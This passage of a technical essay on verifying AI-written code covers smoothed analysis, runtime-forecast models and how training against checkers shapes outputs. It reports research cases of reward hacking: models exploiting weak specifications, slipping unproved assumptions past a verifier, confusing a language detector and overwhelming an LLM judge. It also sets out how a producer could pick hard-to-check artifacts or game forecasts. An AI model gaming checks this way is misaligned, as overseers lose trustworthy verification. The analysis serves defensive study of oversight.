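Here g is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ‖x‖ measures how large the numbers in x are, and E is the average over g. When σ = 0, the formula gives the worst case. When σ is very large, the noise outweighs the input, and the formula gives the average over random inputs. When σ is small but not zero, a low value means that most inputs near even the hardest input are easy.

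### Why hard inputs for the simplex method are isolated

The first success of smoothed analysis was in linear programming, which is maximising a quantity such as profit under linear constraints, such as limits on materials. The points that meet all the constraints form a solid with flat faces. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner, improving the result as it goes. In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Klee and Minty distorted a d-dimensional cube, which has 2^d corners, so that the method visits exponentially many of them. Researchers later found similar examples for almost every rule for choosing the next corner.

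Spielman and Teng's *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, first presented in 2001, proved that one version of the method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n and 1/σ. This version follows the outline of the solid's shadow on a plane. The shadow is a convex polygon, and the method takes at most one step per corner. The turns at the corners add up to 360 degrees, so a shadow with a billion corners must have a great many that are almost flat. That requires the constraints to line up extremely precisely, which independent noise makes very unlikely.

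In the SciLogs interview *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman repeated Teng's analogy that someone wearing boxing gloves couldn't build an example on which the method takes a long time.

The original bound grew as n^86 d^55 σ^−30. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced it to about σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4). Making the noise a hundred times smaller now makes the bound only ten times larger. They also showed that no version of the simplex method can depend much less on σ than this.

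Even for linear programs, it is disputed whether this explains what happens in practice. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that in most real linear programs fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero, whereas the noise makes all of them nonzero. Spielman and Teng had suggested noise that leaves the zeros unchanged. But with that kind of noise, the Klee–Minty cube still takes exponentially many steps under a well-known rule for choosing corners, even if the noise is fairly large. So noise removes the hardness of this example only if it can change the zeros.

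The coefficients in real problems may also depend on one another. In the benchmark problem PILOT4, independently changing the messy-looking coefficients of one constraint by 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

Bach and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what good simplex software does. The software itself slightly perturbs the constraint limits and accepts solutions that break a constraint by a tiny amount. They prove that a simplex method with such features runs in expected polynomial time. SAT solvers can't do the same, because a clause either holds or fails.

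### Adding noise to a formula

In 2007 Uriel Feige proposed a version of smoothed analysis for 3-CNF formulas, which have three literals in each clause. An adversary writes the formula, and then each literal in each clause is independently negated with a small probability, such as 0.01.

Above about 700,000 clauses per variable, this noise makes almost any large formula unsatisfiable. Whatever clause the adversary wrote, the noisy clause fails under any given assignment with probability at least 0.01³, or one in a million. The figure of 700,000 then follows from the same count as for random formulas. As before, the task is to prove that a particular formula is unsatisfiable.

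Feige showed that, for most smoothed formulas with about n^1.5 clauses, or √n per variable, a polynomial-time algorithm can certify that every assignment violates at least one clause. In *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation*, Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar (2021) give an algorithm that certifies the stronger claim that every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. It takes n^O(ℓ) steps for formulas with about n × √(n/ℓ) clauses. This matches the trade-off for random formulas, even though an adversary chose which variables appear together.

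This little noise is enough because flipping a sign with probability 0.01 has the same effect as replacing it with a fair coin toss with probability 0.02. About eight clauses in a million therefore get three completely random signs. Nobody can tell which clauses these are, but the sum-of-squares method works without identifying them, because if it can derive a contradiction from some of the clauses, it can also derive one from all of them.

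It remains to refute clauses whose variables come from an adversary and whose signs come from coin tosses. As with random formulas, the difficult part is ruling out assignments that make an odd number of literals true in nearly every clause. The method is simplest for clauses with four variables, where each clause gives a condition on whether the sum of its variables is odd or even:

- Make a matrix with a row and a column for every set of ℓ variables.
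- If the variables that belong to exactly one of the sets S and T are the four variables of some clause, enter 1 or −1 in row S and column T, depending on that clause's condition. Enter 0 everywhere else.
- Let D be the average number of nonzero entries in a row. If some assignment met every condition, the matrix would have an eigenvalue of at least D.
- When the signs are random and the nonzero entries are spread evenly, they mostly cancel, and no eigenvalue is much larger than √(Dℓ log n).

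Once D is well above ℓ log n, these two facts contradict each other, so no assignment meets every condition. A computer can confirm this by calculating the largest eigenvalue. Larger sets put more nonzero entries in each row, so fewer clauses are enough, but they also make the matrix enormous.

An adversary can interfere by reusing a few variables many times. Some rows then fill with nonzero entries, which produces large eigenvalues even when the signs are random. Guruswami and colleagues built on an earlier observation that only lopsided vectors, with most of their weight on a few rows, reach those eigenvalues. An assignment corresponds to a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1, so its weight is spread evenly across the rows. Grouping the rows by how full they are and bounding each group separately restores the result. Clauses with three variables need a more complicated matrix with some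 rows removed.

Guruswami and colleagues also showed that smoothed formulas with n^0.4 clauses per variable have short certificates, as random formulas do. These certificates rely on small groups of clauses in which each variable appears an even number of times. Feige conjectured in 2008 that every sufficiently dense formula contains such groups, and Guruswami and colleagues obtained their result by proving this up to logarithmic factors. No fast way to find the certificates is known for either kind of formula.

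### Only as easy as random

Guruswami and colleagues conclude that worst-case hardness comes from "islands of pathology", since most formulas near a hard one are essentially as easy to refute as random ones. But researchers believe random formulas are also hard to refute at low densities, so small random changes may not remove the hardness there.

Formulas from circuits have low densities. An AND gate adds one variable and three clauses, so the formula for a circuit made of such gates has about three clauses per variable. With a million variables, the polynomial-time method needs about 1,000 clauses per variable. It could handle a density of three only if ℓ were a sizeable fraction of n, and it would then be no faster than trying every assignment.

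Noise can even make a formula harder for a CDCL solver. The proof that random formulas need long resolution refutations depends on which variables appear together but not on their signs. A formula with the same arrangement of variables and no negations is trivially satisfiable, since every variable can be set to 1. At a high enough constant density, noise almost certainly makes it unsatisfiable, and every resolution refutation of the noisy formula is exponentially long. The eigenvalue method doesn't use resolution, so this limit doesn't apply to it, but it has not yet influenced practical solvers, according to the survey *New Spectral Algorithms for Refuting Smoothed k-SAT*.

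### Noise changes the artifact

Suppose an approver added noise to a formula in the hope of making it easier to check. The flawed voting function from earlier, which returns 1 only when s and a are both 1, gives these clauses:

(¬y ∨ s) ∧ (¬y ∨ a) ∧ (y ∨ ¬s ∨ ¬a) ∧ (a) ∧ (b) ∧ (¬y)

The assignment s = 0, a = b = 1, y = 0 satisfies them and reveals the flaw. If noise changes the first clause to (y ∨ s), the formula becomes unsatisfiable, because s would have to be both 0 and 1 when a = 1 and y = 0. The checker would return a valid refutation, and the approver would accept a flawed function. In a circuit with a million AND gates, noise at this level would flip about 70,000 literals.

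The approver could instead add noise to the program itself, then check and run the noisy version. The proof would then apply to the program that is run, but a randomly changed program would seldom still do its job.

Spielman and Teng's *Smoothed Analysis: Motivation and Discrete Models* points out that random changes to a network can change the answer. Randomly adding and removing 1% of the links would almost certainly break up a group of 300 mutual friends, because every pair in the group must stay linked. Spielman and Teng therefore proposed considering only noise that leaves the answer unchanged. A theorist can assume such noise, but an approver would have to know whether the artifact had a flaw before generating it.

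In a related model, the noise preserves one chosen satisfying assignment, which would correspond to a particular flaw. A polynomial-time algorithm can find that assignment when there are about √n clauses per variable, even if an adversary chose which variables appear together. Basu and colleagues note that no known algorithm for this case matches the known trade-off between running time and clause density for refutation.

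Shuffling the clauses is certain to preserve the answer, but in the experiments described earlier it tended to slow solvers down.

### Where the noise would come from

Smoothed analysis could still explain why hard artifacts are rare if artifacts already contained random noise when the approver received them. Spielman and Teng argue that chance affects most inputs. A bridge's design, for example, depends on the site, the architect a committee happens to pick and the local firms politicians favour.

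Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but each choice depends on the words before it, and training favours programs that work. The randomness can therefore change a program's whole design, not just a few scattered details. No known process perturbs AI-written programs in the independent way that the theorem requires.

The order of events also matters. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the input and random noise then changes it. In *The converse of smoothed analysis*, Aaronson discusses the opposite order, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers had asked about. A random process generates a large set of clauses, and an adversary then chooses which to keep.

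Allan Sly sketched a proof that this makes the problem NP-hard again, even with only n^(1+ε) random clauses for a small ε > 0. He divides the variables into groups. Within each group, the adversary keeps only clauses that hold both when all the group's variables are 1 and when they are all 0. There are so many of these clauses that almost certainly no other assignment to the group satisfies them all, so each group behaves like a single variable. The adversary then picks clauses that connect three groups. With enough random clauses, it can build any 3-SAT formula with the groups as its variables.

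A producer that generates many random drafts and then selects or edits them also acts after the noise, so smoothed analysis gives the approver no protection against that producer, no matter how random the drafts were.

### Asking for many versions

An approver could ask the producer for ten independently written versions of a program, rather than randomly altering one, and use any version that the checker proves correct. The proof would then apply to the program that will run.

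How much it helps to request several versions of a program depends on why checks time out. Suppose 20% of all versions time out. If timeouts are independent, the chance that all ten versions of a program time out is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if 20% of tasks lead to a timeout whichever version the approver checks, the approver still has no proof for those tasks after requesting ten versions. The second case is plausible when the task itself is hard to verify, or when all the versions come from one AI system that tends to produce the same design.

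The approver can distinguish these cases by requesting two versions for each of many tasks. The check should time out on both versions for about 4% of tasks in the first case and 20% in the second. That would be useful evidence about the producer's ordinary work, but not a smoothed guarantee, which has to hold around every possible input. A malicious producer could also submit ten versions that are all hard to check.

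More versions also give a weak specification more chances to fail. If every useful version times out but one version trivially meets the specification, like the voting function that always returns 1, the approver will choose that one.

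## Whether hardness can be predicted from an instance's features

No theory reliably separates easy formulas from hard ones by their structure, but an approver may be able to forecast how long a check will take without understanding why. An *empirical hardness model* is a statistical model that predicts a solver's running time on a new instance. It is fitted to the solver's past runs and bases its prediction on the instance's *features*, which are properties that a program can measure quickly.

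Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham, in *Empirical Hardness Models*, gave a five-step method for building one:

1. Choose a solver.
2. Choose a source of instances.
3. Choose features that a program can compute from the instance alone, without knowing how anyone made it.
4. Run the solver on many instances from the source, and record the features and running times.
5. Fit a function from the features to the running time on most of the instances, and test it on the rest.

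The simplest function is a weighted sum that forecasts the logarithm of the running time T:

log₁₀ T = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w_k f_k

Here f₁ to f_k are the features, and regression picks the weights w that minimise the sum of squared errors. Leyton-Brown and colleagues used the logarithm because regression on T itself would barely penalise large relative errors on easy instances. Predicting 100 seconds for an instance that takes 0.01 seconds would count about the same as predicting 10,100 seconds for one that takes 10,000.

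### Features and a worked forecast

Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, described 138 features for SAT formulas. These are the main kinds:

| Kind of feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Size and density | Numbers of variables and clauses, and their ratio |
| Graph measures | How many clauses each variable appears in, and how tightly neighbouring clauses are linked |
| Balance | How often variables appear with and without a negation |
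| Short solver runs | Number and length of the clauses a solver learns in two seconds |
| Timing | How long the other features take to compute |

The seven clauses for the voting function have 4 variables, a density of 1.75 clauses per variable, and 15 literals, 8 of them unnegated. *DaSAThco* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to tune SAT solvers and relies on 21 simple features like these.

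Suppose an approver has timed a solver on three formulas from one source and recorded two features for each:

| Formula | Variables | Average length of early learned clauses | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 20 | 10 seconds |
| B | 100,000 | 20 | 100 seconds |
| C | 10,000 | 40 | 100 seconds |

From A to B, ten times as many variables means ten times as long. From A to C, 20 more literals per learned clause also means ten times as long. The model that fits all three is

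log₁₀ T = −4 + log₁₀(variables) + 0.05 × (clause length).

For a new formula with 50,000 variables and an average clause length of 30, this gives −4 + 4.7 + 1.5 = 2.2, or about 160 seconds. A real model is fitted to hundreds or thousands of examples and never matches them all exactly.

### Accuracy on a familiar source

Leyton-Brown and colleagues tested their method on auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods. The auctioneer must find the most valuable set of bids that don't claim the same item twice, which is NP-hard. They generated 4,987 auctions, each with about 1,000 bids for 256 goods, and others of different sizes. Even among auctions of the same size, a commercial solver's running times differed by many orders of magnitude.

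A weighted sum of 30 features predicted the solving time to within a factor of ten for 96% of test auctions when their size was fixed, but only 64% when it varied. Adding products of pairs of features raised these figures to 98% and 93%. Size was less important than the researchers had expected. The most useful features included the number of other bids that each bid ruled out.

Clause density is a well-known predictor of hardness for random 3-SAT formulas, but it can't explain why two formulas of the same density take different times to solve. In *Understanding Random SAT*, Nudelman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2004) built models that accurately predicted three solvers' running times, both when the density varied and when it was fixed. So other features also help predict hardness, even in randomly generated formulas.

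Hutter and colleagues compared several statistical methods on 11 algorithms and 35 collections of instances. *Random forests* did best on every SAT collection. A random forest averages the forecasts of several decision trees. Each tree sorts instances into groups by their features and forecasts the average logarithm of the running time in the group. On a mixture of competition formulas, where the solver MiniSat's times varied by almost six orders of magnitude, the typical error was a factor of just under 3. The table gives the typical error for some narrower collections.

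| Formulas | Using only the numbers of variables and clauses | Using all features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Factor of 6.6 | Factor of 2.3 |
| Industrial | Factor of 8.7 | Factor of 3.3 |
| Hardware verification | Factor of about 13 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Software verification | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 1.2 |

These errors are small enough to be useful, but the researchers stopped any run that reached an hour and recorded its time as an hour. For a formula whose run was stopped, a correct forecast means only that MiniSat won't finish within an hour. Since a random forest averages the times in its training data, one trained on these runs can never forecast more than an hour. An approver who needs to know whether a check will take a day or a century would need another method or much longer training runs.

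Forecasts can also take a long time to compute. Computing all the features of an industrial formula took almost four minutes on average and about 100 minutes at worst, longer than the solver was allowed. The quickest features took 24 seconds on average and gave nearly as accurate forecasts. On the software-verification formulas, computing even these took about five times as long as solving the formula with MiniSat. Zulkoski and colleagues note that many structural measures, such as treewidth, also take longer to compute than the formula takes to solve. A forecast is therefore worth making only when the check might take a long time.

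### Choosing a solver

The most successful use of these models has been to decide which solver to run. Different solvers are fast on different formulas, so one can fit a model to each solver and run the one with the shortest predicted runtime. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that does this, which won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition. Hutter and colleagues report that it won another five medals in 2009, using predictions that were usually accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

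Rough forecasts are good enough for choosing a solver because mixing up two solvers matters little when they take about the same time. In the auction study, choosing among three solvers was about three times as fast as always using the one that was fastest on average, even though the other two were much slower on average. The chosen solvers took only 9% longer than perfect choices would have, not counting the time needed to compute features.

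This use is also safe for an approver. If the model picks the wrong solver, the check takes longer or times out, but the solver must still find a flaw or a proof.

### Families the model has not seen

All of these accuracy figures come from tests on instances from the same source as the training data. Hutter and colleagues divided each collection at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, so the training set would usually have contained formulas closely related to a test formula from a particular tool or company. Leyton-Brown and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee" that a model will work on instances from other sources, and a new AI producer is another source.

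Which features predict hardness also depends on where the formulas come from. Zulkoski and colleagues found that formula size was a good predictor on formulas from a single tool but almost useless on a mixture. In the same study, one set of five features accounted for 57% of the variation in solving time on handcrafted puzzles but only 12% on industrial formulas, even after they refitted the weights. A model applied to a new source without refitting could do even worse.

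High accuracy on a mixture of sources can also be misleading. If a solver usually times out on random formulas and usually solves industrial ones, a model can score well just by distinguishing the two kinds, which is of little use for kinds that weren't in its training data.

The model in the worked example could fail in this way. Wayne's experiment, described earlier, included a formula with only 1,019 variables that a solver could not settle overnight. Even if the formula's early learned clauses had averaged 60 literals, the model would have forecast a solving time of about 100 seconds, because the model is based on a source where small formulas are fairly easy.

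In one of Hutter and colleagues' tests, on a varied set of optimisation problems, a regression method made a few forecasts so absurd that its typical error was hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude. A random forest avoids this because it always returns an average of running times from its training data, but its mistakes are therefore harder to notice. Hutter and colleagues' version also estimates the uncertainty of each forecast, which tends to grow as an instance's features move further from the training data. An approver could treat high uncertainty as a sign that the producer is doing something new. This wouldn't help with an instance that has ordinary features but is hard for a reason they don't measure.

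Better features might catch more of these cases. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) points out that handcrafted features often fail to generalise across problem domains and reduce complicated structures to a few summary statistics. It instead uses features that describe patterns of connections in a graph of the problem. There are several other approaches:

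- *GraSS* (2024) combines expert features with a neural network that reads the formula as a graph, and uses them to choose among seven SAT solvers.
- *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) gives a problem to a language model and tests whether its internal activations reveal which algorithm will do best.
- *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026) proposes an approach in which AI agents create the programs that compute features.

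The best methods still used handcrafted features at the end of 2025, according to *GraphBench* (2025). Learned features may capture structure that people overlooked, but a model that uses them still has to learn from examples which structures are slow to check. The most relevant test for an approver would be to leave whole families out of the training data, such as every artifact from one producer or for one kind of task, and see how well the model predicts how long they take to check.

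### Planning checks with a forecast

An approver could use a forecast to set a deadline for each formula, since a single fixed deadline would be too long for some formulas and too short for others. The typical error for industrial formulas was a factor of 3.3. If errors in the logarithm of the runtime follow a bell curve, a deadline of ten times the forecast is long enough for about 97% of formulas. For the formula with a forecast of 160 seconds, the deadline would be about 27 minutes.

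When the check is predicted to take much longer than the approver has, it may be better to ask the producer for a proof or a simpler design before starting. The prediction model's most important features can help identify what to simplify, but they don't necessarily cause the hardness. Leyton-Brown and colleagues caution that when features are correlated, very different sets of them can give equally good predictions. Asking for fewer variables, for example, may produce a smaller formula that takes just as long to check.

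If the producer supplies ten versions of a program, the approver can start with the one predicted to take the least time to check. If the specification is weak, though, that would probably be a version that meets it trivially.

Forecasts could also reveal unusual submissions. If most programs for a task are forecast to take a few minutes to check and one is forecast to take an hour, the approver could ask why. The program might use an ambitious optimisation or contain something unrelated to the task. The approver could also ask why a check took 100 times as long as its forecast. Both comparisons are easy ways to decide where an expert should look, though neither shows that there is a flaw.

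An approver who rejects every artifact that the model predicts will take a long time to check will never find out which, if any, would have been easy to check. To find the model's errors, the approver has to run the full check on a random sample of these artifacts.

### Why a forecast cannot replace the check

A short predicted runtime means the solver will probably finish soon, but it may finish by finding a flaw. Features that predict the runtime well may be almost useless for predicting the result.

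Suppose the voting function inverts the second reviewer's vote, so when s is 0 it returns 1 if b is 0 and 0 if b is 1. Clauses 3 and 4 become (s ∨ b ∨ y) and (s ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬y), and the other five stay the same. The new formula has the same number of variables and clauses, the same density and the same clause lengths. Each variable appears negated and unnegated as often as before. But the original function is sound, while this one returns 0 when both reviewers vote yes and s is 0.

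A model can try to predict the result directly. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown did this in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition* for random 3-SAT formulas at the density where about half are satisfiable. Using features that take little compute to calculate, their model was right about 70% of the time. That is striking, since guessing would be right about half the time, but it would be a terrible basis for approval. If 500 of 1,000 artifacts were flawed and the model was 70% accurate on both sound and flawed ones, the approver would accept 150 flawed artifacts.

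Not knowing whether a formula is satisfiable also makes its solving time harder to forecast. Models are more accurate when researchers fit them separately to satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. In *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown therefore estimate the probability of each result and combine the two forecasts. Suppose a formula has a 30% chance of being satisfiable, and the forecast is 10 seconds if it is and 1,000 seconds if it isn't. Averaging the logarithms with these weights gives about 250 seconds, which is a poor forecast in both cases. An approver would do better to keep the two forecasts separate and use the 1,000 seconds to decide how long to wait for a proof of unsatisfiability.

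### Searching for hard instances with a forecast

The same models can help someone find instances that are hard to check. Leyton-Brown and colleagues used theirs to make harder test problems for auction software. They started with adjustable programs that generate realistic auctions, and used a rough model based only on the programs' settings to generate many auctions that were likely to be hard. They then computed the full set of features for each auction and selected at random, favouring those with the longest predicted running times.

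They tried this on two kinds of auction that had always been easy, one for airport take-off and landing slots and one for time on shared machines. The search produced slot auctions 100 times harder than any they had seen before, and machine-time auctions 50 times harder. The average running time in each new set was longer than the maximum in the old one. The new auctions still took only seconds because the old ones were so easy, but the relative increase is large for a search that changed only the settings of existing generators.

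This weakens two of the defences against a producer that chooses hard instances. One was that a useful task leaves the producer little room to choose, but these instances were still auctions of the same realistic kind. The other was to keep the checker secret, but a producer could fit a model to a public solver and use it to screen thousands of drafts without running the approver's checker. Hutter and colleagues report that short runs of one type of solver often help predict another type's running time, so the public solver wouldn't have to be very similar to the secret one.

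Developers might instead reward a producer for artifacts with short forecasts, hoping to get designs that are easy to check. This could work if the easiest way to shorten the forecast is to simplify the design. But training could also produce designs whose solving time the model underestimates. In the worked example, a formula with 10,000 variables and early learned clauses averaging 60 literals has a forecast of 1,000 seconds. Suppose the producer adds an unrelated, easy part with another 10,000 variables, and the solver works on that part first. If the early learned clauses now average 20 literals, the forecast falls to 20 seconds, although the hard part still takes as long to solve.

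The auction experiment is only indirect evidence about this danger. It searched for instances that the model predicted would take a long time to solve, and the selected instances really were hard, so the predictions remained reliable under that amount of selection. Searching for short predicted times is different, because an instance can score well either by being easy or by being hard in a way the model misses. Training also changes the designs themselves, whereas the experiment changed only a few settings of a generator.

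Developers could refit the model to each new batch of artifacts, using running times from real checks. That would correct the mistakes training had already exploited, but further training might exploit others. Developers could also reward the producer only when the real check finishes quickly. Adding an easy part would then earn no extra reward, but training would be optimising against the checker itself.

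## Whether training against a fixed checker moves outputs toward hard instances

If developers reward a producer only when the real check goes well, the checker shapes what the producer learns. A malicious producer might choose hard instances on purpose, but training could also lead an honest producer to generate them, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common. Whether this happens depends largely on how developers score a timeout.

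### A model of selection

Suppose a producer makes two kinds of output, easy and hard. The checker reaches a verdict on all the easy ones and passes 60% of them. It times out on all the hard ones, which start as 1% of outputs. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. Each round of training multiplies the odds of each kind by its mean reward.

If a timeout counts as a pass, hard outputs have a mean reward of 1 and easy ones 0.6. The odds of a hard output start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, each round. After ten rounds they are about 165 to 99, so about 63% of outputs are hard. If a timeout counts as a failure, hard outputs have a mean reward of 0 and disappear after one round. The table shows the share of hard outputs for these and other scores.

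| Score for a timeout | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 63% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 15% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To find the threshold, let t be the score for a timeout and d the average score of the outputs that the checker settles. A kind of output that times out with probability q has a mean reward of

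qt + (1 − q)d = d + q(t − d).

In this model, training drifts toward hard instances only if a timeout's score, t, is greater than the average score of a settled output, d. In that case, the kinds of output that time out more often score higher and spread. They die out if t is less than d.

The formula assumes that d is the same for every kind of output. Checks of an ambitious design might time out 20% of the time but pass 90% of the time when they finish. The design's mean reward would be 0.72 even if timeouts scored 0, so training would favor it over designs whose checks always finish but pass only 60% of the time. This would make both timeouts and proofs more common.

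The threshold also varies from task to task. Suppose developers give timeouts partial credit of 0.3. That discourages timeouts on a task where 60% of settled outputs pass, but encourages them on a task where only 10% do. Partial credit is therefore riskiest on the tasks the producer is worst at. Developers could instead exclude timed-out outputs from the update, which has about the same effect as giving them the average score.

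Most of the experiments below use a training method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same task, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share p of bad outputs changes under this method:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

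Here η is the speed of training, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the rate at which the checker accepts good outputs minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Bad outputs spread only if the checker accepts them more often than good ones. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

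This gives the same threshold as the simpler model if we replace "good" with "easy" and "bad" with "hard". If timeouts count as passes, J is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so hard outputs spread. But the factor p² makes a rare kind spread much more slowly at first, and a kind the producer never makes can't spread.

### When a timeout counts as a failure

The most direct evidence comes from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (October 2026). Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained language models to write programs that an automatic verifier can prove correct. The programs were in Dafny, a language designed for verification, or in Python, with a verifier called Nagini. The model received a fixed specification and wrote both the program and the hints the verifier needed to find a proof. Checks had a time limit of 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, and a timeout counted as a failure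 to verify.

The table shows how often the largest model's programs passed on tasks it had not trained on.

| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench: algorithms, data structures and small libraries | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| SWE-Proof: behaviour required by real fixes to Python projects | 56.3% | 100% |

A program passed only if its check finished in time, so training moved outputs toward instances the checker could settle, as the threshold predicts. But the pass rate counts both timeouts and mistakes as failures, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer timeouts. The figures are also slightly inflated, because Ma and colleagues reported the version of each model that did best on these same tasks. Most of the DafnyBench programs were only a few dozen lines long.

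If every failure scores 0 and all the attempts at a task fail, GRPO gets no training signal from them because their scores are the same. With a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else, the pass rate on DafnyBench reached only 71.0%. Ma and colleagues reached 93.5% by giving partial credit for *proof obligations*, the separate statements that the verifier has to prove.

Partial credit can bring the timeout problem back, because the credit depends on how many obligations the verifier reports as failed, and a check that stops early may report very few. A program that doesn't compile produces no failed obligations, so Ma and colleagues gave such programs 0 instead of full credit. Timeouts need similar care, because if a program whose check timed out earned credit for every obligation the verifier hadn't reached, it could score close to 1, more than an honest attempt with half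 its obligations proved.

In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) gave a Dafny program a score of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, which would include a timeout. Before training, the average score was 0.022, so a timeout scored higher than the average output. But a program that compiled and failed quickly also scored 0.1, so the rule favoured programs that compiled without favouring ones that were slow to check. The outputs converged on templates that compiled. At the best point in training, the average score was 0.581, far above the 0.1 for a timeout.

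An experiment at ETH Zurich shows that a checker's refusals can strongly change the form of an output. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer in English, including the correct ones. The checker rejected almost everything at first, but one model then learned to answer in Chinese and went on to improve at arithmetic. The other learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language-detection software. Refusing programs that are hard to check may similarly push a producer toward easy-to-check ones, if it can sometimes write them, but it may also push the producer toward tricks like the second model's.

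### Four destinations

Whatever score a timeout receives, training favours the highest-scoring outputs, which may not be the ones the approver wants. This pressure can lead to four outcomes.

| Destination | Why a bad output scores well | Is the instance hard to settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow instances | The check times out, and timeouts score well | Yes, for this checker |
| Gaps in the specification | The output meets the specification but doesn't do the job | Often trivial |
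| Errors in the checker | The checker accepts an output that breaks the specification | Not necessarily |
| Persuasion | A learned judge, such as a language model, gives a wrong output a high score | There may be no precise question to settle |

Complexity theory is mainly about instances that take a long time to solve. It also implies that, unless P = NP, a fast checker that always answers yes or no must make some errors on a coNP-hard question. But the errors that training has exploited in experiments mostly have simpler causes.

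**Gaps in the specification.** Tan read some of the programs behind the rise from 0.022 to 0.581 and found that the model had exploited gaps in the specifications, so the rise was not clear evidence of a large gain in programming ability. A task about packing cowbells required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0. In another task, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier was right to accept both programs, and neither check was hard. Tan then removed tasks with weak or leaky specifications and let the model revise its work using the verifier's feedback. On the remaining tasks, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

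The gap is wider when the producer also writes the specification. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model trained on Dafny learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true, and the researchers had to add another reward to counter this. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that the incentive arises because an empty specification that verifies can outscore a serious one that doesn't, so it gives empty specifications a score of 0.

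A Dafny program can include statements that the verifier assumes without proof, and a verifier used alone will accept the result. Ma and colleagues added an audit that looked for such assumptions and for changes to the specification. The audit's result overrode the verifier's, and unproved assumptions were penalized so heavily that submitting nothing scored better. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, the rate fell to nearly zero.

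In one case the specification was impossible to meet. The model inserted an unproved assumption, and the verifier reported that everything was proved, but the audit rejected the program. The model then considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit. The audit checks for constructs on a forbidden list, so it works only if that list is complete.

Test suites are a more common kind of checker, and they err whenever a wrong program passes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of the same small model on 250 short Python tasks. One was trained with rewards from about three tests per task, and the other with rewards from about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs in an audit had real bugs. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 400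 steps of training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. On new tasks, the two versions were only 0.2 points apart.

Egashira and colleagues got a very different result when their arithmetic checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model improved for a while and then stopped, because it got full reward whether or not its arithmetic was right. When it was "python", the model learned to write code with a made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

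The two experiments gave the models different things to learn. In Zhang's, a wrong program that passed earned no more than a correct one, and a mistake that got past the tests on one task was useless on most others. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. In the other experiment, a single word earned the reward on every arithmetic problem. If timeouts scored well, the greatest danger would therefore be a general trick, such as code that makes the check time out on any program containing it. Designs that happen to be hard to check on one task would probably spread more slowly. Zhang's models were small, though, and larger models or longer training might exploit the same errors more.

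Many developers use a language model as the checker when they can't write a precise specification. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. They periodically examined the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

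A stronger judge didn't fix every problem. Judges who saw the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who compared the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model's. The criteria rewarded completeness, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A more careful judge can't fix this by applying the same criteria, because the gap is in the criteria.

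An output can also be both hard to check and persuasive. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its outputs. This overwhelmed the language model judging them, which then accepted wrong answers. An approver can see when a solver runs out of time on an input it can't handle, but a learned judge normally returns a score anyway, so the approver may unknowingly count the judge's failure to check an output as a pass.

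### Changing the checker during training

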